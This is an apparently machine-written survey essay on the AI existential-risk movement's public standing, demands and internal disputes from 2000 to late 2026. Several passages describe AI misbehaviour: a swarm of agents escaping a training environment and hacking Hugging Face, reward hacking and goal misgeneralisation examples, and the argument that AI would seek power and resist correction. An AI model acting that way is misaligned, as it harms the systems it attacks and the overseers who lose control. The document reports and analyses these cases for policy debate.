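# How the AI existential-risk movement's public standing and influence have changed

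## The movement and its changing fortunes since 2000

The AI existential-risk movement is a loose collection of researchers, donors, campaigners and AI company staff who think advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. An existential risk is one of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Members may share other people's worries about AI, such as job losses, surveillance or the effect of chatbots on children, but existential risk is the main reason they campaign, give money or do research. They have no common organisation or programme, and many dislike the label "doomers", which their opponents often use.

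Opinion of the movement has swung sharply. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers thought its fears unlikely to come true. In 2023 the Secretary-General of the United Nations repeated those fears. In late 2025 White House officials declared them wrong. A year later a US senator proposed banning superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

### The core claim

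The argument has many versions, but most of them run roughly as follows:

1. Companies may build AI systems that exceed human abilities, and they have strong incentives to try.
2. Those systems may pursue goals that people did not intend.
3. A system with such goals may seek power and resist correction, because power is useful for almost any goal.
4. People may then be unable to correct the system or shut it down, and may lose control for good.

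Early advocates expected AI to pass human ability quickly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues took this idea from I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be able to improve themselves, then find further improvements, and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument for existential risk does not strictly depend on such an explosion, since humans could also lose control slowly, but a fast change would leave less time to notice mistakes.

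Researchers call a system "misaligned" when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. This can happen because developers reward a system for something that only resembles what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

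These failures are harmless, and the dispute is about whether anything similar could become catastrophic. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, accepts that power would help an agent reach many different goals, but denies that the agent would therefore pursue power at any cost. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The movement's conclusion depends on a wide range of AI agents seeking power to the point of disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds that neither the existing informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems show that they would. He adds that language models understand human values fairly well. When he asked one whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

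A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an AI agent would do with a task and the means to carry it out. Singal recounts in *Will AI Kill You?* that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents, single-mindedly pursuing their task, escaped a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. The incident weakens Thorstad's reassurance, but it doesn't supply the missing step, because what the agents did is still a long way from seeking power over humanity.

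According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a loss of control would require systems that are capable, that tend to undermine control, and that people deploy where they can do damage. In February 2026, it concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk from future systems remained uncertain.

### The movement and its rivals

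The movement's oldest organizations are small research institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and Cambridge has had a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk since 2012. Newer nonprofits include the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research.

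Much of the movement's money and many of its recruits come from effective altruism, a philosophy of using careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities. Some followers concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe would do more good than almost anything else. An overlapping group, the rationalists, formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early advocate of the movement's core claim, and set out to help people reason with less bias.

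Campaign groups address the wider public. By April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grant-making nonprofit, had funded 30 projects to produce online material about AI safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A newer group, Irreplaceable, started a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

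Worried staff inside AI companies are in a more awkward position. Forlini describes how effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do enormous good but could also destroy humanity. They are helping to build the technology they fear, in the hope of making it safer. Critics can read their warnings as admissions that their work is dangerous or as advertising for it, and both readings recur throughout the movement's history.

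These groups are closely connected. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a large effect on policy for the group's size. They also saw a risk that members would come to think alike. Mother Jones similarly wrote in November 2026 that the term "AI safety" now belongs almost entirely to a small circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risk, and that many premises of their arguments remain hotly contested.

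The movement's most direct opponents are the accelerationists, who want faster AI development and few restrictions. In *The AI Factions* (2026), Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, a group that maps AI politics, describes them as the "Tech Right". She writes that they believe AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that a single federal law should override state laws (preemption). Their main political organization is Leading the Future, a super PAC, or US committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that it started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

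The AI ethics camp, which stresses the harms AI does now, disagrees with the movement for almost opposite reasons. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which excerpts the opening of a December 2025 MIT Technology Review article, notes that members of this camp also favour regulation but tend to think people exaggerate the speed of progress. Many dismiss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work humans can, as science fiction or a scam. Some object to the movement itself. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, takes up an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's intellectual roots reach back to eugenics. It also criticises AI companies for drawing up their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. One can accept the second criticism and reject the first, since who writes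 the rules does not depend on where the idea of existential risk came from.

The movement has found allies between these camps who do not share its central fear. Gage's "AI populists", for instance, think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. They may support the same bill as the movement, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible if it passes.

### Standing, influence and salience

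A movement can become better known without getting what it wants, so it helps to separate its standing from its influence. Standing is how widely people hear the movement, believe it and trust it. Influence is its effect on decisions, and it comes in four steps:

- **Agenda:** officials take up the subject.
- **Text:** a proposal contains what the movement asked for.
- **Adoption:** a body with the authority to do so passes the proposal.
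- **Enforcement:** someone makes companies comply.

A proposal can fail at any stage, even after adoption. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, had a detailed text and passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Virtuwise's *The Year Silicon Valley Buried AI Apocalypse Fears* recounts. In September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading technology companies, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary, which leaves little to enforce.

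The movement's public standing and its influence can move in opposite directions. A frightening incident or a famous convert can raise its standing within days, but its influence depends on who holds office, how much opponents spend and how long legislatures take. A law may also pass after the alarm that prompted it has faded. In late 2025, when the movement was losing the argument in Washington, its members could point to California's recent passage of SB 53, which Obsolete calls the first major American AI safety bill. In December 2026 the position was nearly reversed. The Associated Press cited a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", but Congress had no clear consensus on what a law should contain.

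A third quantity, salience, is the importance people give to an issue compared with other issues. It is easily confused with belief. Someone may believe that AI could destroy humanity and still vote on prices or health care. Forlini cites a Politico poll that measured belief, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is closer to a measure of salience, but the question combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for reasons unrelated to extinction.

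### Six periods

| Dates | Period | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2013 | Fringe concern | A few small institutes warn about superintelligence. Most AI researchers see no urgency. |
| 2014–2022 | Elite interest | Well-known scholars and industry figures take up the idea. It has little place in public debate. |
| Late 2022–2023 | Breakthrough after ChatGPT | Extinction warnings reach the mass media, the United Nations and national governments. |
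| 2024–mid-2025 | Political reversal | Industry optimism gains ground, and a new US administration sets out to remove restrictions. |
| August–December 2025 | Doubt about AI progress | A disappointing model and talk of an investment bubble make AGI look further off. |
| 2026 | Revival | AI security incidents and warnings from company heads renew alarm. By early December Congress has several bills before it and no agreement. |

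The movement's early critics provide the best evidence for its fringe period. In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel of leading researchers. Its chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel also suggested that scientists reassure the public. In his later slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed too alarmist. He wrote that about five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

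So technical progress, as well as advocacy, helped start the period of elite interest. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, wrote that recognised scholars and key figures in the AI industry had endorsed the idea in the previous few years. He added that they treated it as a technical problem of programming the right goals and did not address the surrounding economy and politics. That may help explain why the movement gained standing among scientists for years without asking much of lawmakers.

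ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, let the general public try the technology for themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent AI researchers, left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI, and that month he and hundreds of others signed a statement on extinction risk. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of AI prediction, records that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded by citing scientists who ranked AI with nuclear war. The study criticizes him for presenting this view as the verdict of experts when experts were deeply divided. The movement still gained influence quickly, and Britain and the United States both set up government AI safety institutes around the time of a summit in autumn 2023.

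Observers give different reasons why the movement then lost ground. When chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) treated his exit as the end of serious resistance within the company to releasing AI quickly. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, which reproduces a TechCrunch article, says the industry's profitable vision of useful AI drowned out the warnings. Techdirt's *2024*, which is hostile to the movement, blames advocates for going too far in 2023 and provoking a backlash. The three explanations are compatible, and none of the articles measured public opinion.

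Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered the removal of barriers to AI development that month, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* notes. In May, the industry sought a ten-year bar on state AI regulation. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* ("Defeat for the AI giants", 2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, calls this the turning point: the attempt had roused a coalition against the industry, and the Senate struck out the clause by 99 votes to 1 in July. Trump tried to get the same result by executive order in December.

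After the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". The 20 researchers and advocates interviewed for the MIT Technology Review article did not accept this. Most had pushed back their estimates of when dangerous AI will arrive, but only slightly, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said that their case had never been about imminence. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, also published that August, Wong (2025) found the warnings "more panicked—and harder to dismiss".

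Several events triggered the revival of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic researcher's widely shared resignation in September. Trump officials responded by attacking effective altruism by name, which Forlini interprets as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turned into law. In November the Democrats won control of Congress. The Associated Press reported that by 4 December Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and that other proposals ranged from federal safety standards to mandatory incident reporting. Lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should preempt state rules.

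### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence about these changes covers only part of them. The movement's own statements show what it asked for, and insider accounts show how it saw itself. Polls measure belief and worry, experiments can test how a particular message affects people, and counts of news coverage measure attention. Investment records, laws, election spending and forecasts add evidence about money, power and accuracy. The main difficulty is that many possible causes changed at once. In 2026 AI systems became more capable, agents broke into real organisations, company heads called for a slower pace, local anger at data centres grew, and voters turned against the party in power. Gage warns that the effect of campaign money in the midterms is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026)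 offers another explanation for the companies' calls for restraint, suggesting that the heavy spending of OpenAI and Anthropic, not safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown. A rise in the movement's standing that year is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that its arguments or tactics caused the rise.

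## Public statements: what advocates have asked for

The movement's demands have changed far more than its central fear. Its first organisation set out to speed up the development of advanced AI. By late 2026 its members' demands ranged from outside inspectors in AI companies to a worldwide ban, and some of their sharpest arguments were with each other.

### Research and voluntary principles

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the creation of machines more intelligent than people. He expected these machines to do enormous good. He soon began to doubt that they would do good by default, and in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he asked how programmers could give such a machine goals that would keep it beneficial to humanity. This problem became the institute's main subject after it moved to California in 2005.

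Pueyo traces much of the later discussion to the choice Yudkowsky posed in 2001 between a "friendly" superintelligence and a "hostile" one, with little in between. If everything depends on the goals that programmers choose, there is not much to ask of a government. Pueyo objects with a thought experiment in which programmers have solved the technical problem and their machines serve firms perfectly. Firms that pay out less in wages and dividends have more left to invest, so they outgrow the others. The economy may eventually serve neither workers nor shareholders, even though every machine does what it is told. Nothing the institute asked for in those years would have prevented this outcome.

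In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom set out the argument at book length for a wider readership. He asked researchers to solve the "control problem" of how to keep a superintelligence from doing harm before anyone built one. He also wanted protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, and proposed that developers build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He did not ask for a ban, because he thought never building it would also be a great loss for humanity.

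In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging AI researchers to do more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, many leading AI researchers, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical 2008 panel. The letter was mild, which made it easier to sign. It did not mention extinction, and someone who worried only about faulty self-driving cars could agree with it.

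Two years later the institute gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and there should be strict controls on AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs better versions of itself. Hawking and Musk signed again, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The principles were not binding, and nobody was assigned to check whether signatories followed them. Within a few years Altman and Hassabis were running rival companies in the kind of race the principles were meant to prevent.

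### A pause, one sentence and a prohibition

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that made a much stronger demand. The signers called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Their stated reasons ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humanity. They wanted laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, but no leading laboratory paused. The institute at first accepted names without verifying them, and some turned out to be fake, which made the letter easier to criticize.

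The movement's main split, over how much to ask for, was visible within days of the letter, its first famous demand. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

In May the Center for AI Safety published a single 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, it proposed no measures, named no one who should act and gave no reasons. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, all signed it, though none of them had signed the letter. People could agree with the sentence whether they wanted to stop building AI, regulate it, or let a careful company build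 it first.

Yudkowsky started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally called the Singularity Institute, to hasten superintelligence. In January 2024 its leaders announced that they would put policy and public communication ahead of research. They said research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had gone too slowly and was very unlikely to succeed in time. By May they were describing their objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

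Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that because developers train modern AI instead of writing its behaviour line by line, nobody can choose its goals precisely or reliably identify them afterwards. In their view, a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours would have little reason to keep us alive. They ask governments for a treaty that would put powerful AI chips under international monitoring, ban research into more efficient AI methods and allow the use of force against violators. Owning even nine of the best chips of 2024 without that monitoring would be illegal.

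In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter text that far more people could accept. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon (Donald Trump's former strategist), Susan Rice (Barack Obama's former national security adviser) and Prince Harry, but not the heads of the leading AI companies.

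The institute also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. Other endorsers included Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence, along with trade unions and Christian organisations. Most of those allies have other reasons to distrust the industry. This helps a campaign, because someone who fears unemployment or the concentration of power can support a halt without believing that AI will turn on its makers.

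### Paced development

The most prominent demands of 2026 came from people inside the companies, and Amodei's changed the most. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic had asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks. In January 2026 Amodei still thought transparency laws were the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He advised governments to spare small companies and, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare, to "intervene as surgically as possible". By June he was complaining about the speed of politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving walking tree.

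On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signers said they were writing to the US government because AI research done by AI might soon produce results that people couldn't understand or control. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signers by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever.

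The signers asked for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Gold, 2026). Some headlines made this demand sound stronger than it was. Gold's article, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that the signers wanted the government to slow AI down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) more accurately described the request as one for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause.

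Employees turned to the government because they thought no company could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which every company might prefer a slower race, but any company that slows by itself falls behind. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that governments and companies had to prepare early, because if they waited until they needed to slow down, they would either fail to coordinate or have to use much cruder methods. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the letter, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate a slowdown before the government got involved.

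By 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws were already using the phrase in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called on the laboratories to work together, saying that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. The letter is evidence that the employees' wording reached lawmakers, but not that it changed their minds, because they had already passed laws on the subject.

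Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then asked for an actual slowdown. He gave two grounds. AI was starting to speed up its own development, and the July incident had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had given them. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

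1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

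Amodei stressed that companies would continue training models. He also wanted to deny China advanced chips so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The governments that would have to carry out the later steps were hostile. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump refused to slow down, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

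On 22 November, after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. He called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and asked the whole industry to depart from its default path, but did not say how. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta's own work or asked the government to do so. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a more specific post from the next day, in which Wang pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's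 call for all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving customers, not to self-improving AI.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") describes the details. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose values for these thresholds, although how strict the law is would depend on them.

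Governance researchers had worked out many of these mechanisms years earlier. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, described developers testing their models for dangerous capabilities, pausing when they found them and resuming only once they had met safety thresholds. It set out four versions, from a voluntary pause that relied on public pressure to one required by law. Amodei's September plan relied on voluntary action, but by November his position was close to the legally required version.

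### The demands side by side

| Date | Text | Kind of demand | Of whom | Effect on AI work under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute's founding aim | Faster AI | Its own programmers and donors | Speeds it up |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | Research | Researchers and funders | Little |
| 2015 | Research priorities letter | Research | AI researchers | None |
| 2017 | Asilomar principles | Voluntary principles | Developers | None that anyone could enforce |
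| March 2023 | Six-month pause letter | Pause | Laboratories, then governments | Stops the largest training runs for at least six months |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | A priority, with no measure | Nobody in particular | None |
| 2024 | MIRI's new strategy | Prohibition | Major powers | Ends frontier development |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Prohibition by treaty | All governments | Ends it, and restricts chips and research |
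| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Prohibition until two conditions hold | Nobody named | Depends on where superintelligence begins |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Paced development, as an option | US government | None yet |
| September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Paced development | Companies, then governments | Slows it |
| 22 November 2026 | Wang's statement | A different path, unspecified | The whole industry | None stated |
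| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Paced development by law | Lawmakers | Slows it, and lets regulators block training runs |

The 2023 pause would have interrupted the next generation of models at once, although it sounds milder than the 2025 prohibition. The prohibition would have lasted much longer but might have left every existing product alone. This helps explain how the 2025 statement could attract people who would never have agreed to switch off a chatbot. The statement also left lawmakers with the hardest question, which is how to tell that a company has begun developing superintelligence.

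### Where the movement split

Amodei and MIRI both think that AI could escape human control, but they disagree about whether the people building it can learn to prevent this in time. Amodei regards current models as a "gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. Aaron Scher of MIRI told the Washington State broadcaster TVW that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding would go catastrophically wrong. If he is right, an inspector inside the company will be able to do little to prevent the catastrophe.

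The quarrel stems from a disagreement about what training produces. In his January essay, Amodei treated the idea that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal as a hidden assumption. Yudkowsky complained that Amodei had misrepresented him. In the forum discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*, one participant replied to Amodei that the idea was a carefully argued conclusion. Another had little sympathy for Yudkowsky because he thought Yudkowsky caricatured his own opponents. Neither side has an experiment that would settle the disagreement, because no superintelligence exists to test.

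They also disagree about whether a halt is possible. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Fithian wants laboratories to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates a matching deal with China. Amodei's objection is weaker than it looks, because his own third step also needs a verifiable agreement with China. He could plausibly reply that a country has less to gain by cheating on a modest slowdown than on a complete halt, but that would make a halt harder rather than impossible.

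By the end of 2026, Amodei and supporters of a ban both wanted strong rules. Amodei wanted regulators to be able to stop a training run, which went far beyond the surgical intervention he had recommended in January. But his proposed law would let companies continue unless a regulator found a reason to stop them, while the October 2025 statement called for them to stay away from superintelligence until scientists and the public agreed that it could go ahead. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed such a ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, responded to Amodei's second essay by saying that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026).

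Some positions have hardly changed. Yudkowsky has wanted a worldwide shutdown since at least March 2023, and Amodei was still rejecting a pause in November 2026. Fear of self-improving AI appears in almost the whole series, from the institute's early work to the proposed waiting period. The British magazine Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher's resignation from Anthropic caused such alarm in September 2026, when Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares had already made the same claims. Prospect also reports an objection from outside the movement, by the linguist Emily Bender, that has changed just as little. She argues that the news media treat people in the industry as the only experts, whether they promote AI or predict doom, and ignore those who study its effects on society.

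### Better AI or better politics?

Advocates may have made harder demands because AI became more capable and therefore more frightening, or because they thought they could get more. Different people wrote the texts, so their sequence alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Comparing what the same authors wrote over time is more useful.

Amodei's own explanation is that a pause made "little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter also asked for shared safety rules and outside auditors. These take years to set up, and Amodei was asking for both in 2026.

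His case also offers evidence for the second explanation. In his June essay he wrote that earlier, weaker measures had "felt like all that was possible", which suggests that he had adjusted his requests to what was politically possible. His September essay came out days after the resignation that pushed AI safety into the headlines, and his outline for a law appeared in the month that Democrats won control of Congress. The July hacking incident fits both explanations, because it was a sign of what AI could do and also gave anyone who wanted rules an opportunity to push for them. But Trump was still in office and firmly opposed, so September was a risky time to ask for a slowdown.

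The Future of Life Institute's record is also mixed. Its pause letter came so soon after GPT-4 that new capabilities must have played a part. Its call for a prohibition came two months after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, when progress seemed slower and the White House was openly hostile. Neither new capabilities nor political opportunity explains a stronger demand at that point, unless the opportunity was public support. The institute did have polling in which 64% of Americans agreed with its position and only 5% supported the status quo.

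The political explanation fits MIRI worst. MIRI first changed direction, from building AI to worrying about it, because of an argument, long before any machine was capable enough to cause alarm. When it turned to campaigning in 2024, the movement was losing influence, and MIRI demanded something no major government supported. It said it turned to campaigning because AI was advancing faster than the research needed to control it, which is a version of the first explanation.

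These are all stated reasons, and people can have others. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share sale before Amodei called for a slowdown, as Outlook India notes, and some readers dismissed his essay as marketing. A limit on progress could also suit a company that is already ahead, and Amodei himself presents coordination as a way to do safety work without losing commercial advantage. He could have written the same essay whether or not he was sincere, so actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of his motives. According to Diario TI, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, which leaves the company free to end them.

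## Studies and accounts of the movement from inside

For most of its history, the movement tried to persuade a small number of well-placed people and said little to everyone else. Scholars who have studied it and members who have written about it mostly agree on this, but they disagree about whether it was a mistake. The question has become pressing since 2025, because part of the movement now pays YouTubers and organises marches, while another part fears that a mass campaign would ruin the cause.

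### How the community works

In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to causes linked to effective altruism through his FTX Future Fund. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, had noticed for years that people interested in existential risk formed a close but marginal group, and she wanted to know what would happen once it had money, she told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast transcript. She said some computer science professors had accepted the fund's grants just to get a semester off teaching, without checking what they were meant to promote. The fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

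Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examine its career advice and safety research, as well as the forums, forecasting and prize competitions mentioned earlier.

The study opens with an imaginary student to show how these fit together. She reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, finds the forums, takes up their idea of a career that does the most good, and gets a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Her friends, her employer and her sources of information all come from one network. When thousands of people follow similar paths into companies, universities and policy organisations, a community can reach decision-makers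 without running a public campaign.

The study is better at describing how the community works than at measuring its effects. It doesn't test whether any official made a different decision because of the community. It also deliberately leaves out the AI ethics camp, so it can't show whether the reliance on forums, reputation and a few funders is peculiar to the movement or normal for a young field. Forum posts show what members write to each other in public, which may differ from what they tell a minister in private.

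The contributors to that issue of First Monday reviewed each other's work. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that several papers had struggled to get published because earlier reviewers found them too negative or too sweeping. The editors took this as a sign that computer science discourages criticism of powerful people. They may be right, but authors who share a standpoint are less likely to catch each other's exaggerations. Ahmed and her colleagues saw much the same risk in the AI safety community.

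Ahmed has since interviewed researchers who work on alignment. She presented preliminary findings in May 2025, in a talk announced by the Science & Justice Research Center as *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). In UCLA DataX's interview *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she said the movement's ideas reach the public partly through journalism fellows whom philanthropists fund in major newsrooms, some of whom already share those ideas when they arrive. She added that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI came from AI safety, which could lead readers to mistake a minority view for a consensus. The lists are evidence of prominence, but showing that the fellows' reporting was slanted would require comparing their articles with other people's.

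### Where the ideas came from

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published a harsher critique in the same issue. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their paper with the question of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Their answer is a group of seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The ideas in this group range from enhancing the human body and settling space to giving great moral weight to people in the distant future. Gebru and Torres connect these ideologies to what they call a second wave of eugenics.

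They use the history of ideas, tracing which people, texts and organisations influenced which others, and conclude that profit explains only part of the race to build AGI. As an example, Torres told Hendrix that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, already belonged to these circles and started the company because they thought superintelligence would be the turning point of human history. Google bought it later in the hope of making money. Torres spent ten years in the movement, partly working on AI safety, and left convinced that its ideology was dangerous, and so writes with both inside knowledge and a grievance.

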